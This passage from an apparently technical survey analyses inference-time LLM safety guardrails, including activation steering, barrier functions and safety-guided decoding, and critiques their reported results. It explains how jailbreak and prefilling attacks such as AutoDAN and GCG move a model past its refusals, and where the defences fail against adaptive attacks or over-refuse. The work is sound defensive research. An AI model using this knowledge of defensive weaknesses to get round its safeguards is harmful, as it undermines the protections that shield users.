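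A second comparison is more worrying for the whole approach. Chen and colleagues steered with an ordinary neural-network classifier of about the same size as the polytope. On Llama-2-7B, the network classified more accurately than the polytope (97.3% against 91.2%), but steering with it barely reduced the success rate of the GCG attack, which was 30% without a defence, 27.1% with the network and 0.4% with SaP. On Ministral-8B, steering with the network raised the success rate of the automated attack AutoPrompt from 48.3% to 74.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good defence needs a good geometric model of the space. A likely reason for the network's failure is that steering pushes states into regions its training examples don't cover, and its accuracy on recorded states is not evidence of its accuracy there.

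SaP reduced the average success rate across nine attacks from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama-2-7B. However, Chen and colleagues observed that the steered models, particularly Ministral-8B, produced incoherent text under many attacks. These outputs count as failed attacks and so lower the success rate, even though the user receives neither a refusal nor a harmless answer.

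### Where jailbreaks go

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) doubt that flat boundaries can describe jailbreaks. They recorded hidden states for 32,507 prompts, mostly on Vicuna-7B, an open model without much safety training. Harmful prompts that the model refused formed a cluster, and jailbreak prompts fell outside it, most clearly in the lower and middle layers. They argue that the model detects harm only when the hidden state is inside the cluster, and that a jailbreak works by moving the state out of it in any direction.

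SaP corrects a hidden state by moving it to where responses are harmless, while Gao and colleagues want to move it back to where the model recognizes a harmful request and refuses.

They also conclude from low-dimensional projections that harmful and benign states are not linearly separable in most layers. This is weaker evidence against flat boundaries than it sounds, because two groups can overlap in a projection and still be separable in the original 4,096 dimensions. The linear probes in LiSeCo scored about 90% on toxicity, although they were not tested on jailbreaks.

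Their method, Activation Boundary Defense, squeezes outlying coordinates of the hidden state towards the average:

$$x' = \mu + a \tanh\big(b\,(x - \mu)\big).$$

Here $x$ is one coordinate, $\mu$ is the layer's mean, $a$ limits how far the result can be from the mean, and $b$ sets how far from the mean the squeezing begins. With $\mu = 0$, $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, a coordinate of 0.2 hardly changes, while a coordinate of 6 becomes 1.99. Values near the mean stay almost unchanged only if $ab$ is close to 1, as it is here. An automated search chooses the layers and parameters before deployment. At run time the method applies a fixed function, so its effect depends on the input, but it doesn't optimize each query for safety.

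Gao and colleagues report an average defence success of over 98% in their abstract, but 86.5% in the larger of their tests, on 520 harmful requests, up from 51.7% with no defence. Most of the shortfall comes from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves fluent jailbreak prompts, against which the defence succeeded only 20.8% of the time. They counted a defence as successful if the response contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a response that apologizes and then complies would count as a success. They also say that the method, like TSA, depends on the model's existing safety training.

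### BarrierSteer's correction

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, allow the boundary to curve and still correct the state with a formula. Their method, BarrierSteer, borrows the control barrier function from control theory, where engineers use it to keep systems such as robots within safe limits. A barrier function $b(h)$ gives each state a number, with high numbers for safe states and negative numbers for unsafe ones. The controller limits how fast this number may fall, and the limit tightens as the state nears the boundary, where the number is zero.

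To apply this to a language model, Tran and colleagues treat generation as the movement of a point. Let $v = h_t - h_{t-1}$ be the movement that the model proposes, which is the difference between its hidden states at two successive tokens. Let $b$ be the barrier's value at $h_t$ and $g$ its gradient there. BarrierSteer looks for the movement $u$ closest to $v$ that obeys the speed limit:

$$\min_{u}\; \lVert u - v\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } g\cdot u + \alpha b \ge 0.$$

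For a small movement, $g \cdot u$ is roughly the change in the barrier. When $b$ is positive, the barrier may fall by at most $\alpha b$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. When $b$ is negative, the barrier must rise by at least $\alpha$ times the size of the violation.

If $v$ already satisfies the condition, then $u = v$. If it doesn't, the cheapest repair is to add some multiple of $g$, because moving sideways to $g$ adds distance without changing $g \cdot u$. So $u = v + \lambda g$ for some $\lambda$, and the repair should go only as far as the limit:

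$$g\cdot v + \lambda\lVert g\rVert^2 + \alpha b = 0.$$

Solving for $\lambda$ and covering both cases at once gives

$$u = v + \max\big(0,\; -(g\cdot v + \alpha b)\big)\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the model's next update would move the state one unit to the right, $v = (1, 0)$, and the barrier falls in that direction, with gradient $g = (-1, 0)$. The barrier's value is $b = 0.5$ and the strength is $\alpha = 1$, so the barrier may fall by at most $\alpha b = 0.5$. The update would lower it by 1, so the formula adds $0.5 \times (-1, 0)$. This gives $u = (0.5, 0)$, and the state moves half as far.

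In practice BarrierSteer would not correct this state, because it intervenes only when a barrier is below zero. With $b = -0.2$ it would intervene, and the same $v$ and $g$ would give $u = (-0.2, 0)$, a small step backwards. Lowering the strength to $\alpha = 0.01$ gives $(-0.002, 0)$, which is almost no movement. Nearly all of the correction in this example comes from cancelling the movement towards harm, and $\alpha$ adds only a little. That would explain why a strength of 0.001 was enough to cut attack success on Qwen2-1.5B from 23.9% to 0.2%.

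The formula solves the stated problem exactly, but that problem approximates a curved boundary as flat, so $g$ is reliable only for short movements. BarrierSteer also measures $b$ and $g$ at the new state $h_t$ but adds $u$ to the old state $h_{t-1}$. The difference is negligible if the two states are close together, but they may be far apart because successive tokens can be very different words.

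Speed is the main attraction of the formula. A correction takes about 2 milliseconds, against 191 for SaP's 100 gradient steps.

### Merging several barriers

BarrierSteer normally uses four barriers, each a small neural network. Training pushes safe states to satisfy all four and unsafe states to violate at least one. With several barriers there are several conditions on $u$, and the simple formula covers only one. Tran and colleagues therefore merge the barriers into a smooth stand-in for the lowest of them:

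$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa b_k(h)}.$$

With more than one barrier, $B$ is always below the lowest $b_k$, so if $B$ is at least zero, the state satisfies every barrier. A larger $\kappa$ makes the gap between $B$ and the lowest $b_k$ smaller. For example, if two barriers both equal 0.5, $B$ is 0.493 with $\kappa = 100$ but −0.19 with $\kappa = 1$, which would make the state a violation although it satisfies both barriers. Using a smooth formula instead of the true minimum therefore adds some excess caution, especially when $\kappa$ is low.

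Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each risk category in the WildGuardMix dataset, and merged them. The share of harmful responses fell from 22.8% to 0.86%. Merging is an approximation, yet it did better than solving the original problem with all 14 conditions kept separate, which left 1.82%. They attribute this to a low $\kappa$, which takes more of the barriers into account. But they used $\kappa = 0.01$, and with 14 equal barriers that puts the merged barrier $B$ about 264 below their common value. Unless the barriers' values run into the hundreds, every correction then responds to a large violation that is mostly an artefact of the formula.

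The merged barrier may therefore perform better partly because it applies a much stronger correction. Tran and colleagues report no over-refusal or accuracy figures for this experiment, so the side effects of the stronger correction are unknown. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, lowering $\kappa$ from 100 to 1 cut MMLU accuracy from 71.0% to 44.3%, which suggests that they could be large.

### What the theorem guarantees

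The theorem in *Barrier Steering* assumes that the merged barrier $B$ is smooth and that, over a single step, the hidden state moves as the simple model of motion predicts. Under these assumptions, a state inside the safe region stays inside after the correction. For a state outside, the violation shrinks to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its previous size.

The second part is a weak guarantee. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor is 0.905, so a correction has to remove only about a tenth of the violation, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ only about a hundredth. Tran and colleagues state that one correction may not bring the state into the safe region. LiSeCo's guarantee is stronger in this respect because its corrected state always satisfies the probe, but this is possible only because its boundary is flat.

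Neither guarantee covers the generated text. The barrier is a learned score, so it can accept unsafe states. Even when it is accurate, it applies only to layer 20, where BarrierSteer acts, and the later layers and the choice of token can still turn an apparently safe state into a harmful sentence. Tran and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and claim no worst-case guarantee.

The barrier's training labels come from a HarmBench classifier, which labels each complete response, and every token in the response inherits that label. In an unsafe response, the opening "Sure, here is" therefore counts as unsafe, like the instructions that follow. This probably helps the barrier react early, much as StreamGuard does by forecasting harm. But it also teaches the barrier which states tend to occur in harmful responses, including some in which the model is not doing anything harmful.

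### Results against static attacks

Tran and colleagues divided HarmBench's 400 text behaviours into 320 for training and 80 for testing. They generated attacks on both sets with the same nine methods, so the test used new harmful requests but the same styles of attack as the training. All nine are static attacks, prepared without regard to the defence. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent. For SaP and BarrierSteer, the rate is also averaged over repeated training runs.

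| Model | No defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 23.91 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06 | 6.88 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 5.35 | 0.66 |

These results are very good, and the comparison with SaP looks lopsided. SaP's 23.91% on Ministral-8B is far above the 3.3% that Chen and colleagues measured. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to their stricter split, since earlier tests of SaP included behaviours that also appeared in its training data. None of the steering strengths they tried for SaP on Gemma-2-9B brought it below 8%.

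The averages hide some variation between training runs. On Ministral-8B, AutoDAN succeeded 6.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.5 over five runs. Four runs at zero and one at 32.5% would give those figures. An operator trains a barrier once and deploys it, so the chance of training a bad one matters more than the average.

Here too, the judge is not independent, because the same HarmBench classifier labelled the training responses and decided which test attacks succeeded. Results on static attacks are also weak evidence of how the defense would perform against a determined attacker. On Gemma-2-9B, static attacks had a success rate of zero, but an attack that adapted to the defended model succeeded 53% of the time.

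Tran and colleagues ran a control that the TSA paper lacks, to test whether BarrierSteer works because it detects unsafe states or because it corrects them well. On Gemma-2-9B, they kept the learned barrier as a trigger but replaced the correction with a fixed one. Attack success was 18.2% when they added a fixed steering vector whenever the barrier fired, and 12.5% when they instead removed a fixed direction from the state. BarrierSteer's own correction reduced it to zero. So most of the benefit comes from computing a direction and distance for each state.

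This seems at odds with Chen and colleagues' finding that a neural-network classifier was a poor guide for steering, because BarrierSteer's barriers are also neural networks. The two methods train their networks with different losses and move the state in different ways, and either difference might explain the conflicting results. An experiment that varied one at a time would help show which does.

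### Steering strength and lost abilities

A higher strength improves safety but has drawbacks. The next table shows the trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B, in per cent. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems.

| Strength α | Static attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.89 | 27.60 | 55.69 | 24.94 |
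| 0.001 | 0.20 | 28.00 | 55.72 | 13.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 29.44 | 55.65 | 12.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 60.13 | 50.24 | 12.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 76.93 | 37.80 | 7.25 |

Raising the strength from 0.01 to 1.0 removes the last 0.66 points of attack success, but it also increases over-refusal from 29% to 77% and lowers MMLU accuracy from 55.7% to 37.8%. The gain against static attacks is far too small to justify these losses by itself. The reason to use a higher strength is that it generally weakens adaptive attacks on this model.

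The right strength also varies between models. Tran and colleagues write that their main results use 0.01, but the figures for Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B and Llama-2-7B match their runs at 0.1, and only Qwen2-1.5B's match 0.01. At 0.1, Qwen2-1.5B refuses 60% of safe prompts, but 0.01 leaves Ministral-8B open to static attacks, which still succeed 8.6% of the time on average. Raising Ministral-8B's strength from 0.1 to 0.2 increases over-refusal from 21% to 68% and cuts GSM8K accuracy from 62.6% to 10.3%. An operator would have to tune the strength for each model, and on some models the usable range is narrow.

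Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer achieves its gains while maintaining performance on MMLU and GSM8K. That is fair for three of the four models, whose GSM8K accuracy stays within two points of the original. But Qwen2-1.5B's GSM8K accuracy falls by about half, from 24.94% to 12.95%.

The strength of the correction doesn't seem to be the cause, because accuracy is already down to 13.03% at 0.001. Accuracy on this model also drops to 12.63% with SaP, and to 12.43% and 13.12% with the two fixed-direction methods. Such similar scores from four different interventions suggest a shared cause, perhaps the way the steering code attaches to the model during the test. Tran and colleagues don't explain the drop. If the steering is to blame, MMLU would be a poor test of the damage, because a model can answer its multiple-choice questions with a single letter, whereas a GSM8K solution runs over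 many tokens and gives the corrections many chances to derail it.

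## Guiding the choice of each token

BarrierSteer and SaP change the hidden state from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. A guardrail can instead change the probabilities directly. This requires the model's most likely next tokens, their probabilities and a safety score for each token. In the novelist's story, the model might next write either "Dear", which would open the phishing email, or "She", which would continue the scene. The guardrail makes "She" more likely.

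### The reweighting rule

Most of these methods follow a rule that Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derive:

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\, e^{\lambda V(v)}}{Z}.$$

Here $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, $V(v)$ is the score of the text with $v$ added (high means safe), $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score affects the choice, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model gives "Dear" 80% and "She" 20%, and their scores are 0.1 and 0.9. The probabilities become 45% and 55% with $\lambda = 2$, and 7% and 93% with $\lambda = 5$.

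The rule solves a version of the general problem, in which a guardrail weighs safety against distance from the unmodified model. Mudgal and colleagues look for the probabilities $q$ that maximize

$$\lambda \sum_v q(v)V(v) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p).$$

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

$$\ln Z - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(q \,\Big\Vert\, \frac{p\,e^{\lambda V}}{Z}\right).$$

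$Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical. So the reweighted probabilities are the only solution.

The rule never removes a token. Even at $\lambda = 5$, the model has a 7% chance of choosing "Dear", and a long response gives it many such chances.

### Scoring unfinished text

The word "Dear" is harmless by itself, so its score has to be a forecast, like StreamGuard's. Mudgal and colleagues give a reward only when the response ends, and define $V$ as the expected reward if the unmodified model writes the rest.

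Computing $V$ exactly would mean finishing every candidate many times, so a network called the prefix scorer predicts it instead. One training method, from an earlier system called FUDGE, samples a response from the model and uses its final reward as the target at every position. A single target can be misleading, since "Dear" sometimes opens a harmless letter, but the targets are right on average. The other method uses the scorer's own average prediction over the possible next tokens as the target, except at the end, where it uses the true reward. This lets the scorer learn from responses that the model didn't write.

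ARGS skips this training. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the $k$ most likely tokens and pick the one with the highest value of

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v) + w\, r(v),$$

where $\mathrm{LM}(v)$ is the model's own output for the token, $r(v)$ is an ordinary reward model's score for the text so far with $v$ added (high means good), and $w$ is a weight. With $k = 10$, the average reward of responses to a set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts rose by 19.56% over always picking the likeliest token. The same reward model had guided the search, but GPT-4 also rated ARGS as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons.

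Khanov and colleagues trained their reward model on pairs of complete responses, but here it has to rate fragments, which seems to cause problems. As they raised $w$, the reward of the finished responses rose and then fell, even though a higher $w$ gives the reward more influence over every choice. They suggest that a high weight favours short-term rewards. A token that raises a fragment's score can evidently lead to a finished response that scores lower.

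Looking further ahead before choosing reduces this problem. In a blockwise variant of their method, Mudgal and colleagues sample several continuations of a few tokens each, keep the one that the prefix scorer rates highest, and repeat. This variant reached the same reward as Best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. In RAIN, which Yuhui Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model explores some continuations, rates how harmful its own text is, and rewinds to try others if the ratings are poor.

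### Removing tokens instead of reweighting them

The reweighting rule changes the token odds at every step, including in responses that would have been safe anyway. It also magnifies errors in the score. If the scorer rates one token 0.1 too high and another 0.1 too low, the odds between them shift by a factor of 2.7 at $\lambda = 5$.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold $c$ instead. The guardrail discards every token whose predicted safety is below $c$ and keeps the relative odds of the others unchanged. With $c = 0.3$, it discards "Dear". An error of 0.1 in the predicted safety then matters only for tokens that score within 0.1 of the threshold.

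They also limit how often the filter interferes with a response that would have ended safely. The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a prompt gets 1,000 responses from the unmodified model, 100 of them unsafe, and the forecasts are exact. Among responses whose forecast ever drops below 0.3, at least 70% end up unsafe. There are only 100 unsafe responses, so at most 143 can drop that low, and at most 43 of those are safe. The filter therefore interferes with no more than 43 of the 900 safe responses, or 4.8%. In general, if the model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the limit is

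$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For a jailbreak prompt that the model answers safely only a fifth of the time, the formula gives a limit of 171%, which has no effect because it is above 100%. The formula also requires exact forecasts. When the scorer is learned, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of safe responses, which restores a limit that holds on average for similar traffic.

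$V$ forecasts the outcome as if the unmodified model wrote the rest of the response, but the filter stays on. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, if the forecasts are exact, this can only make the expected outcome safer than the forecast. In practice, the guardrail draws a batch of candidate tokens and, if none passes, takes the one with the highest score, so a token below the threshold can still get through.

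On three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. Reweighting raised it to 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. However, these figures come from a robustness test that compared heavy filtering with light reweighting. The filter's permitted rates of unnecessary intervention were 45%, 85% and 65%, and the actual rate is generally close to the permitted one. Reweighting used $\lambda = 0.2$, which by the formula above can shift the odds between two tokens by at most 22% per step. Across a wider range of settings, the filter kept responses closer to the unmodified model's, and its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar to its rivals' or somewhat better. The same Llama model labelled the scorer's training data and judged the results.

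### A harm budget

A threshold on each token doesn't limit the total harm in a response. InferenceGuard, the method of Ji and colleagues, limits it with the harm budget described earlier. In that example, two tokens had left 0.2 of a budget of 1, so the search rejects a third token that would use 0.4. A third token that used only 0.1 would leave 0.1 for the rest of the response.

The balance becomes part of the state, the information on which the next choice depends. Two half-finished responses may have similar hidden states but different balances, so a continuation that is acceptable for one may exhaust the other's balance. Once the balance is in the state, the infinite penalty for exhausting it can replace the constraint, and the search only has to minimize the task cost (low means helpful) plus any penalty.

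A method is "almost surely safe" if it has zero probability of producing a response that exceeds the budget. Over-budget responses have infinite cost, so if they had any positive probability, the expected cost would be infinite. If the best policy, or way of choosing tokens, has a finite expected cost, it is therefore almost surely safe.

The theorem assumes that a policy of finite cost exists, which requires some way of answering the prompt that always stays within the budget. It doesn't prove that there is one. It also assumes that costs are never negative, so later text can't bring the total back within the budget, and that the hidden states contain everything needed to predict costs and later states. It doesn't provide a method for finding the best policy.

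InferenceGuard departs from the theorem in several ways. One is that its penalty is finite, which changes what counts as optimal. With a penalty of 1,000, breaking the budget once in 10,000 responses adds only 0.1 to a policy's expected cost, and the policy may lower that cost by more than 0.1 by being more helpful. Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal costs approach those of the infinite case as the penalty grows, but any real system has to use a finite penalty.

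The search also covers only a small fraction of the possible responses. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and extends those, so a response limited to 128 tokens takes about four rounds. A network called the critic takes the hidden states and the balance as input, and predicts whether the finished response will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. If every continuation looks unsafe, the search tries once more, banning the tokens that failed at each position. If they all still look unsafe, it continues with them anyway, so it can return a response that exceeds the budget.

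Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has. The questions came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. In the table, "safe" is the percentage of responses with a total cost of at most 10, and a higher reward means a more helpful response. The rows for Best-of-N and beam search, which extends the best few partial responses at each step, show the largest searches that used the budget.

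| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 29.47 | 6.15 | 75.89 | 5.83 |
| ARGS with a price on harm | 75.8 | 3.21 | 81.0 | 2.26 |
| ARGS with the cost model | 81.6 | 0.19 | 98.4 | 0.01 |
| Best-of-N with the budget | 65.74 | 7.78 | 97.76 | 9.01 |
| Beam search with the budget | 61.79 | 8.69 | 97.36 | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.14 | 7.08 | 99.7 | 10.26 |
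| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04 | 6.81 | 100 | 10.27 |

The safety rates of 91.04% and 100% are the best for each model, with almost no loss of reward on Beaver. The reward column matters because a method can have a high safety rate and a low reward. ARGS reached 98.4% on Beaver with a reward near zero, mostly because it gave very short answers.

The budget explains only part of the improvement on Alpaca. Ordinary beam search with the same budget and the same number of samples (128) reached 58.89%, and doubling the samples added only three points. InferenceGuard without its critic reached 88.14%. It differs from beam search mainly in making a second attempt with banned tokens, which the theorem doesn't cover. Banning tokens may also damage the prose. One sample answer from Alpaca includes the phrase "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality".

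The same cost model guided the search and decided which responses were safe, so 100% means that every response stayed within a budget of 10 according to that model. Many of the average costs that Ji and colleagues report are negative, including −2.94 for Beaver with the critic, although the theory rules out negative costs. Unless the software counts negative costs as zero, harmless text adds to the remaining budget and can offset a harmful passage elsewhere in the response. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

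### Why more searching can lose to Best-of-N

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested token-level search against a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's response, such as "Step 1: Prepare the content:", and the model continues from there. They prefilled ten tokens, let Llama 3 8B write at most 32 more, and guided the search with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier. They measured computation in TFLOP, or trillions of arithmetic operations.

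With about 90 TFLOP per prompt, the attack succeeded roughly 50% of the time against Best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing one. The more elaborate searches did worse because they use so much compute running the classifier. Comparing four possible next tokens takes four classifier calls at each position, so following a single response for 32 tokens takes 128 calls. Best-of-N calls the classifier once for each finished response.

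| Search | Setting | Attack success | TFLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2 children | 0.781 | 122 |
| Beam search | 4 children | 0.562 | 320 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | No lookahead | 0.906 | 81 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2 steps of lookahead | 0.875 | 87 |

Increasing the number of continuations that the search tries from each partial response, called "children", from two to four cut attack success by 22 points and multiplied the computation by 2.6. Qiu and colleagues conclude that more exploration makes the search less efficient, but their measure of efficiency doesn't firmly support this. They divide $\ln(L/\text{compute})$ by the attack success rate, where $L$ is an upper limit on computation that they chose. With their limit of 500 TFLOP, two children score 1.80 and four score 0.80. With a limit of 5,000 TFLOP, four children score higher than two, at 4.89 compared with 4.75.

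The sample is also small. This experiment used a tenth of the dataset, and all four success rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests 32 prompts. The benefit of lookahead would then amount to one prompt. The comparison with Best-of-N at equal computation is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on $L$ and the later results on the full dataset are consistent with it.

### Scoring every next token at once

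Saffron-1 is a version of Llama Guard that scores every token in the vocabulary in one call, so beam search needs only one call per partial response, however many tokens it compares. The search considers only tokens to which the language model assigns a high probability, and it stores the computation for openings that partial responses share to avoid repeating it.

To train Saffron-1, Qiu and colleagues had Llama Guard rate conversations token by token, which gave them 4 million scores. The model reads the text up to some point and learns to predict the rating Llama Guard gave after the actual next token was added. It gets no feedback on other possible next tokens. Tokens that never appear in the training data would therefore get arbitrary scores, so the search bans them.

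The ban doesn't cover a common token in an unfamiliar place. "Dear" may appear thousands of times in the model's training data but never after the current sentence. Qiu and colleagues report that most predictions fall within 1 point of Llama Guard's rating on a scale from −10 to 10, but they can check predictions only for tokens that Llama Guard has rated. A search also looks for the highest predicted score, where an overestimate does the most harm.

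In the main test, every method had as much computation as Best-of-N needs for 32 responses. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.660 | 0.897 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.435 | 0.794 |
| Beam search | 0.415 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-N | 0.285 | 0.582 |
| Saffron-1 | 0.175 | 0.409 |

Saffron-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce attack success to around 0.4, while Best-of-N needed about 190. Saffron-1 was still more efficient when Best-of-N used the same storage scheme, which is good evidence that the number of classifier calls was the bottleneck.

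The protection is modest in absolute terms. Even when the search tracked 64 partial responses, a third of the attacks on HEx-PHI still succeeded. The 32-token limit also excludes any harmful content that comes later. Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so they can't show how often the search spoils a harmless answer. An operator would need to train a separate version for each model family that uses a different tokenizer.

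Other methods reduce the computation needed for scoring in different ways. FaRMA makes fewer calls to the reward model, and RAD uses a reward model that processes text in only one direction, which takes less computation, according to Chittepu and colleagues. In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues use no reward model. They run two small language models, one with extra safety training, and use the difference between their next-token probabilities as the safety signal.

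### Fixing the opening words

A prefilling attack works because the first few words of a response strongly influence the rest. Gradient-Controlled Decoding, from researchers at Amazon, uses the same effect for defense by starting the response to a suspicious prompt with "Sorry, I can't".

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) identifies suspicious prompts by measuring how the model's weights would have to change to make a given reply more likely. It pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to its weights, without changing them, then does the same with "Sorry". Gradients computed beforehand for ten harmful and ten harmless example prompts are used to find the groups of weights where harmful prompts give similar gradients and harmless ones don't. The guardrail flags a new prompt only if, in those groups,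 both its gradients point in nearly the same direction as those of the harmful examples.

The method computes gradients for each query but doesn't use them to update anything. It has no score to improve and no alternatives to compare, so it is a filter with a fixed response rather than a per-query safety optimizer. If it flagged the novelist's prompt, the novelist would get a refusal instead of any version of the story.

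The guardrail guarantees only that the response to a flagged prompt will start like a refusal, because it writes the first one or two tokens itself, whatever the decoding settings. Chiniya and colleagues' phrase "deterministically guaranteed refusal" goes too far, because the model writes everything after that opening and can apologize and then comply. A model can go against an opening that it didn't choose. For example, in Qiu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 with no defence resisted 10% of prefilling attacks on HEx-PHI and 34% on Ai2 Refusals. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that the detector misses.

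Missed prompts are common on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. The table compares the method with GradSafe, an earlier detector that uses only the "Sure" gradient. All figures are percentages averaged over several models.

| Test set | Detector | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | GradSafe | 7.11 | 5.00 |
| XSTest | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 3.33 | 9.00 |
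| ToxicChat | GradSafe | 1.55 | 33.60 |
| ToxicChat | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 2.54 | 27.32 |

Chiniya and colleagues say that their method cuts false alarms by 52% at comparable recall, the share of harmful prompts caught. That figure roughly matches the XSTest result, but there the method also misses nearly twice as many harmful prompts. On ToxicChat it catches more harmful prompts but raises more false alarms. In both cases it reduces one kind of error and increases the other, which an operator could also do by moving GradSafe's threshold. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the second gradient improves the detector.

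The false alarms include a prompt asking how to get a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. Chiniya and colleagues propose adding such prompts to the harmless examples. They say they chose the thresholds using the 20 example prompts, but the curves they present for choosing thresholds come from ToxicChat and XSTest. If they tuned the thresholds on those test sets, the error rates on new prompts would probably be higher.

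## Choosing among complete responses

Guardrails that work token by token have to score text that isn't finished. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it scores only complete responses. With a harm score $h$ (high means harmful), it returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{i \le N}\; h(y_i),$$

where the $y_i$ are $N$ independent samples from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists its attractions: it is simple, needs no extra training and works with almost any model. Qiu and colleagues, who found it safer than tree search for the same computation, suggest that tree search does well in mathematics partly because many attempts can vote on one final answer, whereas a safe response has no single right answer to vote on.

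### What repeated sampling can find

If the model answers a prompt harmlessly with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ responses is harmless is $1-(1-p)^N$. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, an undefended Llama 3 resisted about 10% of prefilling attacks on HEx-PHI. If the chance of a harmless response were 10% on every prompt, 32 responses would include a harmless one 97% of the time. Yet 58% of the attacks succeeded with 32 responses to choose from. Either the chance must be far below 10% on many prompts, so that all 32 responses are harmful, or the safety classifier must often pick a harmful response when a harmless one is available.

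Best-of-N picks one of $N$ responses sampled from the model, so it can't make any response more than $N$ times as likely as it was before. Keeping $N$ small therefore keeps the guarded model close to the unmodified one, as the distance term does in the general formula. But if the score favours a harmful response, that response can still become up to $N$ times as likely, which is a large increase.

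### Filtering, ranking and revising

Picking the least harmful response tends to favour refusals. Suppose the model generates four responses to the novelist's request. One is a story that includes the phishing email, two are stories that leave it out, and the fourth is a polite refusal, which has the lowest harm score. Best-of-N with a harm score returns the refusal. A common alternative is to filter first and then rank. The guardrail uses the safety score to discard unsafe responses, then returns the remaining response that a reward model rates most helpful. If nothing passes the filter, it returns a fixed refusal.

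A third approach is to revise one draft repeatedly. In *MetaSC* (2025), the model writes a response, criticizes it against a safety specification and rewrites it. A further step then rewrites the specification for the next round. RAIN's rewinding is another form of revision.

According to *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), methods that work on outputs refine only what the model is already inclined to write. This is strictly true of Best-of-N, which needs about 700 samples for an even chance of finding a response that the model writes once in a thousand attempts. Revision is less restricted because the critique becomes part of the prompt and can make a rare response likely.

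Revision can also make a response worse. *RedDebate* (2025), which has several models criticize one another's answers, found that some safe answers became unsafe during the debate, particularly those from Llama and Phi models. A guardrail that revises should therefore score every version and return the one that scores best, as TSA does, instead of always returning the last.

### Deriving a price on harm

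Filtering treats a response that barely passes the same as one that is completely harmless. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, instead ranks all the candidates by $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the harm score, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm.

The score comes from a problem with a harm budget. Let $\pi$ be a distribution over complete responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's distribution and $\tau$ the highest acceptable average cost. LARA starts from

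$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to } \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \tau.$$

The usual way to handle such a limit is to replace it with a charge of $\lambda$ for each unit by which the average cost exceeds the budget. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \tau\big) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\tau.$$

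The last term is the same for every $\pi$, so it can't affect the choice. What remains is the ordinary problem of maximizing a reward while staying near the reference model, with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward. The solution has the same form as the reweighting rule for tokens:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - \lambda c(y))/\beta}.$$

The table applies three prices to three candidates, which could be the story with the email, the story without it, and a refusal.

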